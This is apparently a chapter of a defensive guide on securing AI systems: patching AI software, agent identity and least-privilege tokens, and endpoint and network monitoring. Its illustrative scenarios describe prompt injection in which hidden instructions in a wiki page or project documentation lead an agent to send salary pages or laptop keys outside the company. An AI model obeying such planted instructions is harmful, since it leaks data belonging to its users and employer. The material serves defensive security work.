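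Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in published software. They would not include a company's failure to apply wiki permissions in its own search, because no software maker would issue an advisory about it. The counts also all omit attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and they do not show whether a particular company's controls would have worked.

The studies give good reason to keep conventional security at the centre of AI work, because most published flaws in AI software are of familiar kinds. They do not support handing over a fixed percentage of threats to existing controls, and the severity of the 41 flaws is a reason not to neglect the threats that remain.

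### Signs of a bad sort

A reviewer can often spot a poor sort without knowing the system well.

- Nothing has a condition attached. Existing controls rarely fit a new AI system without some adjustment, so the team has probably sorted by the names of controls and not by how they run.
- The reason for a handover is "covered by ISO 27001", with no mention of a particular control.
- The owner learns about the handover from the reviewer.
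- "Data poisoning" or "model theft" appears once, with one owner, despite its several routes.
- The AI team has kept threats that it plans to meet entirely with encryption and account reviews. It may be about to duplicate another team's work.
- A threat has disappeared from the list with no reason given.
- The drawing shows a chatbot that only answers questions, but staff have been using it to send email since March.

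## Patching and vulnerability management

Much of the staff chatbot is ordinary software that the company's patching team can maintain. The model is harder, because the team has no patch to install when a sentence in a wiki page makes the model give a wrong answer. People call both software flaws and this kind of model failure "vulnerabilities", so a threat list that assigns "vulnerabilities" to the patching team will give the team work it can't do.

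### What a patching team can take over

A patching team can manage a component if it has a version number, its maintainer publishes fixes, and someone has permission to install them. Five kinds of AI software usually meet these conditions.

| Software | Examples | What the patching team needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems and drivers | Linux, drivers for graphics processors (GPUs) | Which driver versions the machine-learning libraries support |
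| Model-serving software, which loads a model and answers requests | vLLM, Ollama | When a restart would interrupt users |
| Machine-learning libraries | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Which notebooks and training jobs keep their own copies |
| Vector databases | Milvus, Qdrant | Whether an upgrade means indexing the documents again |
| Agent frameworks | LangChain, Langflow | Which tools and credentials each agent has |

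The chatbot's model runs on the supplier's servers, but the company still has to patch the web server, the vector database and the libraries used by the script that copies the wiki.

Two flaws made public in April 2025 show how much this routine work can matter. One was in Langflow, a tool for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 because an outsider could run code on the server with a single web request and no login. The attack doesn't involve a language model. On 5 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that attackers have already used.

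The other flaw, CVE-2025-32434, scored 9.3 and affected PyTorch, a library for training and running models. PyTorch models often come in a file format that can contain code as well as weights, and Python runs that code when it opens the file. A safer setting was supposed to load only the weights, but a crafted file could run code even with it on. The advisory reported no attacks.

In both cases the maintainers had released a fixed version before the flaw became public, so teams that upgraded routinely were already safe, unlike those that had frozen their versions. But upgrading PyTorch does not protect a script that turns off the safer setting. Companies can avoid that problem by accepting only formats that store nothing but numbers, such as safetensors, although the numbers may still be poisoned.

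### Why AI software escapes the programme

Data scientists often install libraries themselves, separately for each project. Ten notebooks on one server may use ten versions of PyTorch, while the company's inventory has a single entry for Python. A team may also rent a GPU cluster for a weekend, delete it before the monthly scan, and start the next one from the same outdated disk image. Scanning the image itself would find vulnerabilities that the monthly scan misses.

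Model files are easy to miss because they look like data. An employee who would need approval to install a program can often download a model without asking anyone, even if opening the file runs code.

The OWASP AI Exchange suggests that organisations without an inventory start by surveying their current AI use and AI ideas. CERT-In (2026), India's national computer emergency response team, recommends looking for AI that staff use without the organisation's knowledge ("shadow AI"). It also recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists the components of an AI system so that a security team can quickly check whether a new flaw affects it. A survey is a reasonable way to find projects, but it would probably miss some of their software components, because few people could list from memory every library their notebook loads.

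Some teams knowingly keep an outdated library because upgrading it might change the model's results. Automated tests would show whether it does. The OWASP AI Exchange says that AI engineers often neglect such tests because they mistake a model's good performance for proof that the code is correct. It also advises keeping track of which code, configuration, training data and model belong together. A team that can return to a working combination can patch quickly with less risk.

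### What no software patch removes

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. Security staff who have dealt with SQL injection may expect prompt injection to have a similar fix.

Developers use parameterised queries to stop attackers from running database commands through a form field. A parameterised query sends the application's command with a placeholder and supplies the user's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value, however the attacker words it.

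A language model has no such gap between instructions and data. It reads both as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Developers can mark the wiki passages as data, and David C accepts that this makes attacks harder. But the marks are also tokens, and the model may still follow an instruction that appears between them.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker persuades a program with high privileges to misuse them. Developers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk that organisations have to manage through design and operation. He says a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate this risk.

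His claim is about the model, and a company may still be able to rule out a particular consequence, for example by blocking outside images and links on the chatbot's web page. David C therefore puts most weight on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

An advisory about prompt injection in an agent framework may describe a fix to a tool that ran any command the model passed to it. The update is worth installing, but an attacker can still get the model to misuse the tool in ways the new version allows. The patching team can close its ticket once the update is installed, but the AI team should keep prompt injection in its threat model.

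Evasion has no general patch either. A spam filter learns a dividing line between spam and ordinary mail from examples, and some spam will always fall on the wrong side. Retraining moves the line, but spammers can then look for new wording that gets past it.

Poisoned weights are hard for a patching team even to detect. A vulnerability scanner compares version numbers with a list of known flaws, and a poisoned model can have the right version number. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show that the company's file matches the one the supplier published, but not whether someone poisoned the model before publication.

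### Substitutes for a patch

The AI team has four main ways to respond to these weaknesses. Each needs its own tests, because each can fail or cause damage in a different way.

| Response | What it can do | What to test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Remove the effect of known bad samples, or teach the model to recognise an evasion | The original attack, variations on it, and accuracy on ordinary cases |
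| Change the model version | Replace weights that are poisoned or easy to manipulate | Every earlier attack test, plus the prompts and tools that worked with the old version |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Block some attacks | Reworded attacks, other languages, and harmless text that the filter might block |
| Cut privileges | Limit the damage from a successful attack | Whether the system refuses the forbidden action, and whether permitted tasks still work |

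Retraining works against poisoning only if the team can find and remove the bad samples. If the team can't, it may do better to restore a version of the model from before the attacker had access, provided it kept one. The fraud detector from the earlier example would then miss some recent kinds of fraud until the team retrained it on clean data.

Filters are attractive during an incident because they are quick to install. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and advises caution about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. A filter that blocks a recent attack may be useful for a few days, but it doesn't justify removing prompt injection from the list of threats.

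Cutting privileges is the easiest response to test. If a database account has no permission to delete records, every attempt to delete them will fail, however the attacker words the prompt. When the defence depends on the model's behaviour, an attack may fail many times and then succeed. Suppose a hidden instruction works once in 100 independent attempts. A tester who tries it 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it work (0.99^20), and would need about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. Test reports should therefore give the number of attempts as well as the result.

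The same tests are needed when a model changes for an unrelated reason, such as lower cost, because the new version may be better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

### Hosted models that change on their own

A company normally decides when to install new software, but with a hosted model the supplier may decide instead. Many suppliers offer dated versions of a model as well as a general name that always refers to the newest one. If the chatbot uses the general name, its model can change without the company's approval.

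Choosing a dated version of a model gives the customer more control, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. They may also change the filters or other software around a model without changing its name. The customer then has a new system to assess, but its own change records contain no entry to prompt the assessment.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells model providers to allow for extra assessments after significant changes, such as deploying a new model, and suggests model testing or simulated attacks to confirm that a fix has worked. A provider's tests can't show how the new model will behave with the company's system prompt, wiki pages and permissions.

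The company should run its own set of tests on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing. For the chatbot, the set could include pages with hidden instructions and ordinary questions with known answers. The application should also log the model version the supplier reports, so staff can link a sudden rise in failures to a model change. The contract can require notice before a version changes or is withdrawn, and a named person should receive that notice. If a new version fails the tests and the old one is unavailable, the company may have to switch off some functions until it has a remedy.

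### Whether normal deadlines are fast enough

A threat model that relies on patching holds only if organisations install patches before attackers exploit the flaws. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* reports that the NCSC's 2024 guidance suggested updating internet-facing software within five days, and operating systems and applications within a week. Many organisations take much longer. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring of CISA, who cite a Verizon study which found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

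Attackers are considerably faster. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's threat analysts found that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before a patch was available.

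Patching is still useful despite that average. A few flaws that attackers used long before a patch existed can pull the average below zero, and most flaws are never exploited. Patching also protects against attackers who start using a flaw after its patch is released. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which at least two groups of attackers used a flaw before the patches came out and three more did so afterwards.

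The number of flaws under attack is also growing. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Better detection could explain some of the increase.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Google's average has fallen by 70 days since 2018, but 64 days of that fall came by 2024, before the models that worried governments in 2026. Their warnings are mainly about the future. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC expects AI to speed up the discovery of flaws and produce a surge of urgent updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that, when the NCSC issued that warning, software vendors were using Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to find and fix flaws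 in their products, while the public had no access to these tools.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* reported no sign of misuse at the time of writing, but Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that, according to the NCSC, attackers increasingly use such models to find and exploit flaws. Even if attackers gained nothing from AI, a wave of vendor fixes would give patching teams more work without more staff.

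### The new official deadlines

CERT-In went furthest in its guidance of 25 May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* reports that the guidance gives organisations an indicative 12 hours to deal with internet-facing flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Qualys' *CERT-In's AI Vulnerability Blueprint* (2026) also lists limits of three days for critical flaws on valuable internal systems and five days for high-severity flaws. Qualys sells vulnerability-management software, so it has a commercial interest in urgent patching, but it correctly points out that a company whose change board meets weekly can't meet a 12-hour deadline through its normal process.

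CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, and gave the use of AI as one reason for it. US civilian agencies must meet its deadlines from 7 December. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the four facts that determine each deadline:

- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue,
- whether untrusted people can reach the affected system over a public network,
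- whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack,
- whether a successful attack gives partial or total control.

The deadlines range from three days to the system's next major upgrade. In the most serious cases the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

CISA aims to speed up a small number of fixes by postponing others. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, 1 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Both could be right, since 1 per cent of a long list can still be many urgent fixes.

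*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for US agencies, has brought forward its new rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. Most of its older certified services scan monthly, which FedRAMP calls insufficient. Unless providers have evidence otherwise, they must assume that attackers can automate an exploit. They may also reduce a risk temporarily, for example by taking a system off the internet, instead of applying a full fix at once. A company that hosts its own models could sensibly adopt both rules, because upgrading a machine-learning library may need several days of testing.

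### When an AI host needs a shorter deadline

The table applies CISA's scheme to the two flaws from 2025 to show where the scheme suits AI hosts and where it doesn't. The table assumes an attacker can automate the Langflow attack, which needs only a web request, but not the PyTorch attack, which needs someone to open a file.

| Flaw and host | In the KEV catalogue | Publicly exposed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
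| Langflow, open to the internet | No | Yes | 3 days |
| Langflow, internal network | No | No | 60 days |
| Langflow, internal network | Yes | No | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| PyTorch, internal training server | No | No | Next major upgrade |

The first row works well, because a company that met the deadline would have fixed an exposed Langflow server weeks before the flaw entered the catalogue. The last row is too lenient for a server that regularly opens models from the internet. The attacker doesn't need to reach that server over a network, because an employee will bring in the model file. If the company treated the server as exposed and the attack as automatable, the deadline would fall to three days.

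A company should therefore set a shorter deadline for an AI host in any of these situations:

- Files or text from outsiders reach the vulnerable component. A server that screens CVs may be on an internal network, but any applicant can send it a document.
- The host opens model files from outside the company.
- The host stores valuable weights, confidential training data or keys to other systems. Patching the host later won't recover anything a thief has copied.
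- An agent on the host can run commands or change records elsewhere.

A notebook server that holds only public data, opens no outside files and has no route to other systems can keep the normal patching deadline. Shortening every deadline would recreate the problem CISA is trying to solve, because the patching team would again be unable to tell which work is urgent.

When no patch exists, or testing will take longer than the deadline allows, the company needs a temporary measure. Qualys lists CERT-In's suggestions, which include isolating the system, restricting access and disabling the affected feature. AI features are often easier to switch off than older systems. If the staff chatbot is unavailable for two days, employees can search the wiki, whereas a payroll system may have to keep running. The patching and AI teams should agree in advance who can decide to switch off an AI feature,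 and the assumption record for patching should name that person and the host's patching deadline.

A host that was open to attack before the patch also needs an AI-specific check. An intruder may have altered the weights, training data or vector store, and the patch will not undo those changes. The AI team should compare all three with copies from before the flaw became exploitable, or rebuild them from trusted sources.

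## Identity and access

When a model can't be patched, reducing its privileges limits what an attacker can do through it. The identity team already manages privileges for most of the company's systems. The team normally assumes that a request from an account reflects what the account's holder wants. That assumption is less safe when a language model writes the request after reading a wiki page that an attacker could have edited.

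### What an identity programme already provides

ISO/IEC 27002 covers most of this work in six controls. The table applies them to the staff chatbot.

| Control | What the identity team does | Staff chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 5.15, access control | Sets rules for who may use which systems and information | Employees may use the chatbot, contractors may not |
| 5.16, identity management | Creates, tracks and removes identities | The script that copies the wiki has its own account and a named owner |
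| 5.17, authentication information | Issues and protects passwords and keys | The key to the supplier's model is in a secure store |
| 5.18, access rights | Grants, reviews and withdraws permissions | People who leave the company lose access that day |
| 8.2, privileged access rights | Restricts powerful accounts | Only two administrators can change the system prompt |
| 8.3, information access restriction | Makes systems enforce the rules on particular information | The wiki shows salary pages only to managers |

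An AI system still needs all six controls, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says agents do too. ISO/IEC 27002 has guidance on managing identities for non-human users and on granting privileged access only for as long as a task needs it, so a mature identity team may already do both.

### One request, followed twice

Suppose the company turns the chatbot into an agent by giving it one tool that opens wiki pages and another that sends email. A junior employee asks it to summarise the onboarding pages and email the summary to a new colleague. Someone has hidden an instruction in one of those pages, telling the model to open the managers' salary page and send it to an outside address, and the model follows it.

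The table shows this request run twice. In the first run, the agent has exactly the employee's rights. In the second, it uses its own account, which can read the whole wiki because the agent serves the whole company.

| Step | With the employee's rights | With the agent's broader account |
|---|---|---|
| Open the onboarding pages | The wiki allows it | The wiki allows it |
| Open the salary page | The wiki refuses, because the employee is not a manager | The wiki allows it |
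| Email the outside address | The mail system allows it, but the agent has no salaries to send | The mail system allows it, and the salaries leave the company |
| Afterwards | The log shows a refused request | The log shows ordinary page views and an email |

The employee's rights protect the salary page only because a junior employee isn't allowed to read it. If a manager had made the same request, the first run would have ended like the second. Even from the junior employee's session, the attacker could have taken anything that employee is allowed to read.

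Lending the agent the employee's login has another drawback. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that sharing credentials with agents makes it hard to establish who did what. In the first run, it would look from the log as if a junior employee had tried to look up managers' pay.

### Why the access checks pass

In the second run, the attacker turned the agent into a confused deputy. Every access check worked as designed. The wiki confirmed that the request came from the agent's account and that this account was allowed to open the salary page, but it could not check whose instruction the agent was following.

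The usual fix in ordinary software is to make the program pass on the identity of the user it is serving. This helps less with an agent, because nothing in the model's next request reliably shows whether the user's question or a hidden instruction caused it. Passing on the user's identity limits the agent to the user's access rights, but an attacker can still direct it to use those rights.

Audit logs and access reviews may not reveal that an AI agent is misusing its permissions. In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published guidance describing such a case. According to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, the agencies warn that an over-privileged agent acting under a trusted identity produces audit logs that look legitimate. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the scenarios in the guidance include compromised agents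 approving payments and modifying contracts. An access review would find that such an agent's permissions matched those approved for it.

### The same problem in a search index

The staff chatbot had a version of this weakness before it had any tools, because its search ignores the wiki's permissions and uses its own broad access for each employee. OWASP also describes this as a confused-deputy pattern, although a curious employee can trigger it without an attacker being involved.

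In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026), Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute recommend applying the user's permissions when the search runs, through the company's existing access system. The search should remove passages the user isn't allowed to see before they reach the model. An instruction in the system prompt to withhold salaries is a poor substitute, because a user may get the model to ignore it.

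The AI team could store each page's permitted readers alongside its passages. That makes searches fast, but the list misses any permission changes made since the script last copied the wiki. The search could instead check each passage's permissions in the wiki, which is slower but uses current permissions. A sensible compromise is to narrow the results with the stored list and then check the few remaining passages against the wiki.

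Even if every page has the correct permissions, a chatbot can combine pages into an answer that the user should not see. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, ask how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has compiled from several sources. For example, an employee may be allowed to read both the desk plan and the list of expiring leases, but not to know that an office is about to close. The wiki has no permission setting for that inference, so the company would have to decide which sources the chatbot may search together.

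### Testing a search for missing permissions

OWASP lists questions that a team should ask about retrieval, including whether the search matches the source's permissions and what happens when a check fails. The AI team could turn them into a test:

1. Put an invented project name on a page that only managers can open, and let the script copy the page.
2. Search for the name from a manager's account. If nothing comes back, the page is not in the index and the rest of the test would prove nothing.
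3. Search from a junior employee's account and read the log of retrieved passages as well as the answer. The model may have received the page without mentioning it.
4. Withdraw the manager's access to the page and search again from that account. Then delete the page and repeat the search from an account that could still open it. Note how long the passage stays available each time, including in saved answers.
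5. Switch off the permission check. The search should now return nothing at all.

The third step catches a fault that testers miss if they look only at answers. A model that declines to discuss salaries already has them in its input, and a better-worded question from another user may reveal them. If several customers share one service, testers should also run the same test between two customers' accounts.

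### A separate identity for each agent

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rejects both designs from the example above. He would give every agent its own identity. If an agent is doing a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what both it and that person are allowed to do.

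The agent's rights for that request are *U ∩ A*, where *U* is everything the user may do and *A* is everything the agent may do. Suppose the company's agent may read any wiki page but send email only to colleagues. The junior employee's request now fails on two counts, because the employee may not read the salary page and the agent may not email an outside address. A manager's request would open the salary page, but the agent's own limits would still prevent it from sending the page outside the company.

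Some agents have no single user. Thakker's example is an agent that sorts support tickets for the whole business. It runs under its own identity, can read the queue, and can change only labels and routing. Such an agent needs especially tight permissions because there is no *U* to limit it and because it constantly reads text from outsiders. A customer who hides an instruction in a ticket might get the ticket sent to the wrong department, but could not make this agent issue a refund.

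The OWASP AI Exchange recommends keeping a register of active agents that records each one's capabilities and human owner, and reviewing their credentials regularly, as for privileged human accounts. The reviewer should check an agent's total access across all systems, because it may have grown since anyone approved it. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, calls this growth "authority drift". An agent gains the access of each system it connects to, developers add tools to solve immediate problems, and nobody narrows a broad permission once the agent works.

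Separate identities make the log clearer, but the OWASP AI Exchange cautions that an identity shows who acted, not whether anyone intended the action.

### Tool access and task-limited tokens

Under deny-by-default, an agent can use only the tools that someone has explicitly allowed. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this the most critical design pattern for agent security. The OWASP AI Exchange goes further, recommending permissions for each operation, separate credentials for reading and writing and, where possible, limits on the details of a call. For example, the company's agent might be allowed to send new messages but not to forward existing ones.

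These checks can't determine whether a permitted action makes sense. They would all allow an email that gives a colleague the wrong bank details.

Agents usually prove their right to use a service with a key or token. A long-lived key is the quickest to set up, but NIST points out that it does not prove who is using it and often gives access to far more of a service than the task requires. People also leave keys in configuration files and logs.

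A task-limited token allows only particular actions on particular resources and expires quickly. For the onboarding request, it could let the agent read the onboarding pages and send one email to the named colleague within ten minutes. Neither hidden action would work, even if a manager had made the request.

The application should fix these limits before the model reads any pages. If the model could request more rights partway through, the hidden instruction could tell it to do so. Fixing the limits in advance is easy enough for a narrow request, but harder when an employee asks the agent to "sort out everything for the new starter". Booth and colleagues' open questions include how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

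Thakker warns that refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new tokens when old ones expire, can undo the benefit of short token lifetimes. A thief who copies both a short-lived token and the refresh token stored beside it has long-lived access. Thakker prefers to tie tokens to the machine that requested them. NIST recommends a similar protection called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which the program must also prove that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

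### Delegation that cannot widen rights

Agents can pass work to other agents. The company might replace the email tool with a separate mail agent that has its own account and can write to anyone. The first agent, following the hidden instruction, could then ask the mail agent to send messages that it isn't allowed to send itself.

The OWASP AI Exchange requires each agent to delegate only a subset of its own rights. If an agent delegates a task to a mail agent, the mail agent may do only what the first agent is allowed to do for that request, even if the mail agent's own account has broader rights. The Exchange recommends a signed token that names both agents, the permitted scope and an expiry time. The mail system would check this token itself rather than rely on the mail agent's claims.

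A new specification called Transaction Tokens is designed to carry this information along a chain of people and agents. NIST lists it among the standards still evolving, so a company may have to build part of this itself or avoid long chains for now.

Delegation rules do not determine who may receive the result. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that when a user asks for information to be sent to other people, the recipients' permissions matter as well. For example, a junior employee who may read the onboarding pages might ask for them to be sent to a new colleague who is a contractor without access to them.

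### Enforcement outside the model

All these limits must operate in software that the model cannot override. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends a design in which a policy engine decides whether to allow each action, and a separate component in front of the tool blocks any action the engine denies. The agent receives only the outcome. If the engine stops responding, the component blocks every action.

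The engine should also keep a running total, because five hundred customer records sent to a colleague in an afternoon may be theft even though each message was permissible on its own.

Some companies put a proxy between the agent and other services, so that the agent never holds a credential. Thakker supports this but has seen it go wrong. A proxy that adds credentials to whatever request the agent makes is another confused deputy. The proxy needs to check which agent is calling, whether the destination is allowed and what that agent may do there.

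The OWASP AI Exchange also suggests automatically narrowing an agent's permissions once it reads untrusted content, by removing tools that write, read sensitive data or send anything out. This would defeat the hidden instruction, but it would also block the email that the employee wanted. The company could ask the employee to approve the email, or it could treat the wiki as trusted, though that is hard to justify when any employee can edit it.

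The OWASP AI Exchange ties each approval of a high-risk action to its exact details, so that an agent can't obtain approval for one recipient and then write to another. Frequent approval requests are also risky, and NIST compares them to attacks that send a user login prompts until the user accepts one to make them stop. It would be reasonable to require approval for any email this agent sends to an outsider but not for short messages to colleagues, accepting that a few of those may be wrong.

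### Whether existing identity controls carry over

Wavestone and OWASP seem to disagree about how much an identity team needs to add for AI. Wavestone counts identity among its green teams, which can rely on existing controls, and sees only "a slight nuance" for AI applications. The OWASP AI Exchange calls for a whole authorisation framework for agents. It says existing identity systems may lack short-lived tokens, permissions that change during a task, and fine-grained control at scale.

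Much of the difference between Wavestone and OWASP comes from the kinds of system they address. Wavestone's advice covers who can use an AI application and who can reach its source code, training data and input, and its analysis does not mention agents. OWASP's framework covers what the AI system itself can reach. An identity team could follow Wavestone's advice for a fraud detector and OWASP's for an agent without contradicting itself.

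The type of system explains only part of this. The original staff chatbot had no tools and would count as an AI application in Wavestone's sense, but its search still needed a new permission check.

The OWASP framework departs less from existing practice than its length suggests. OWASP rates ISO control 8.2 as fully covering limits on a model's privileges, except that the control does not account for a model that misbehaves. NIST says that identity teams have faced most of the problems with agents for decades, and that standards for dynamic, tightly scoped tokens already exist. A company that issues such tokens to its cloud software has a head start over one that relies on shared passwords.

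| System | What carries over | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter, or chatbot without company data | All six ISO controls | Entries for the new accounts and assets |
| Chatbot that searches company documents | Logins, accounts and the source's permissions | A check of each user's permissions in the search |
| Agent that acts for one person | The user's existing rights | The agent's own identity, limits on tools and task-limited tokens |
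| Agent that works for the whole business | Accounts and reviews for programs | Tight limits on tools, since no user's rights cap the agent |
| Agents that delegate to one another | The controls for each agent | Signed delegation that can only reduce rights |

The identity team can issue the accounts and tokens for the lower rows, but the AI team has to specify which actions an onboarding request needs, because the identity team can't know that. The threat model should still include the risk that an attacker misuses those actions.

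### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet produced a standard that a company could use to show it has covered agent identity. Its February concept paper proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned.

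Several smaller pieces have followed the concept paper. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that NIST also outlined a demonstration that month, in which agents would identify themselves and receive permissions in a software-development environment. On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth and three colleagues.

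Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's ten tenets. Each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST wants delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions to work together to prevent confused deputy problems. It acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

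The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, similarly warns that people expect fine-grained results from access-management systems whose use and deployment are still maturing. A product marketed as supporting agent identity may therefore handle logins well and delegation badly, so a buyer should test both.

The planned NIST project will produce a practice guide with example implementations, but the concept paper excludes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and, at least at first, agents from untrusted outside sources. If the final scope stays the same, a company could follow the guide closely and still have a RAG chatbot that shows salary pages to junior staff.

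### Evidence of over-privileged agents

The 2026 figures on over-privileged agents are weak. Zuplo cites survey data from Kiteworks, a security company, in which 63 per cent of organisations said they could not enforce limits on the purposes for which agents act, and 60 per cent said they could not quickly stop a misbehaving agent. Both companies sell products in this area, and Zuplo cautions that the figures come from a vendor. The survey also doesn't show how many agents have more access than they need, because an organisation that can't enforce such limits may still have agents with modest permissions.

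A theft in August 2025 is better evidence of the possible damage. Kovalsky, of the security vendor Netskope, describes how attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. The tokens gave the attackers the same broad access that Drift used for its own work. They took data from more than 700 organisations and then searched it for more credentials.

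The attackers could use the tokens without manipulating a model, so defences against prompt injection would have made no difference. Tokens with narrower permissions would have exposed less data, and tokens tied to Drift's own machines would have been much harder to use elsewhere. Both measures extend ordinary identity work, and each company that connected Drift could have asked about them before approving the connection.

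## Endpoint, network and monitoring controls

A stolen token like Drift's passes every login check, so a company may discover the theft only from what the thief does next. Endpoint, network and logging teams look for that activity and limit how far it can spread. They already deal with many of the threats to an AI system's files and servers. They have more trouble with agents that the company has approved, and few scope statements make them responsible for protecting outsiders from the company's own AI.

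### What the existing controls do

ISO/IEC 27002 covers most of this work in its controls on endpoint devices (8.1), logging (8.15), monitoring (8.16), segregation of networks (8.22) and web filtering (8.23).

| Control | What the team does | AI threat it reduces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint detection | Records which programs run on a machine and what they open, and can cut the machine off | Malware that copies weights from an engineer's laptop | An approved program doing something harmful |
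| Device management | Enforces disk encryption, updates and a list of permitted software | Loss of training data with a stolen laptop | AI features inside a permitted browser or editor |
| Network filtering | Blocks connections to destinations that the company has not approved | Malicious code that sends data out | Data that leaves through an approved service |
| Segregation | Keeps groups of machines on separate networks | An intruder moving from an office laptop to the training servers | A shared service that both networks can reach |
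| Central logging | Copies records to a store that users of the machines cannot alter | Attackers who erase their traces | Prompts and tool calls, if the application never records them |

Suppose an engineer keeps a copy of the company's language model on a laptop. With seven billion parameters at two bytes each, the file is 14 gigabytes. If someone steals the laptop, disk encryption protects the file. If someone uses malware instead, the endpoint software may recognise the malware or notice an unfamiliar program reading a very large file. Sending the file out would then take about 37 minutes at 50 megabits per second, which should stand out in the network records. A thief could make the transfer harder to notice by sending a gigabyte a day for two weeks. Segregation is the stronger defence, because engineers work with the weights on a server that has no internet connection and don't need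 a copy on their laptops.

These controls do little to stop someone from copying a model's behaviour by sending it questions, because questions are its normal traffic. Monitoring file sizes also won't detect the theft of a 400-word system prompt.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, applied such controls to itself from April 2026. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and expanded monitoring on its machines. All of these measures would be familiar to a conventional security team. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

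### A coding agent on a staff laptop

A coding agent reads and edits source code, runs commands and installs software to complete a task a developer describes. It often runs under the developer's account. The device team has approved it, the endpoint software treats it as legitimate, and the network filter already allows the sites it uses.

Suppose a data scientist asks a coding agent to get a downloaded project working. The project's documentation contains a hidden instruction to collect any keys on the laptop and post them to a code-sharing site, and the agent follows it. The endpoint software records an editor opening a command line, a command reading a configuration file, and an upload to a site that half the department uses. The data scientist does all three on most working days. A rule strict enough to catch the theft would also raise an alert whenever anyone published code.

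The difference is that nobody asked for the upload. To establish that, an investigator needs the data scientist's request, the documentation the agent read and the commands it chose. Standard endpoint software may record only the commands.

The company can reduce the problem by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a short list of permitted destinations and none of the developer's keys. A sandbox also makes detection easier. If the agent's work requires only four destinations, an attempt to contact a fifth is easier to notice than it would be among the hundreds of connections a developer's laptop makes in a week.

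A second model can also check the agent's actions before they happen. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, this model can review actions that need elevated permissions and either block them or ask the user. The upload in the example might not need elevated permissions, so the company would have to set those permissions with theft in mind.

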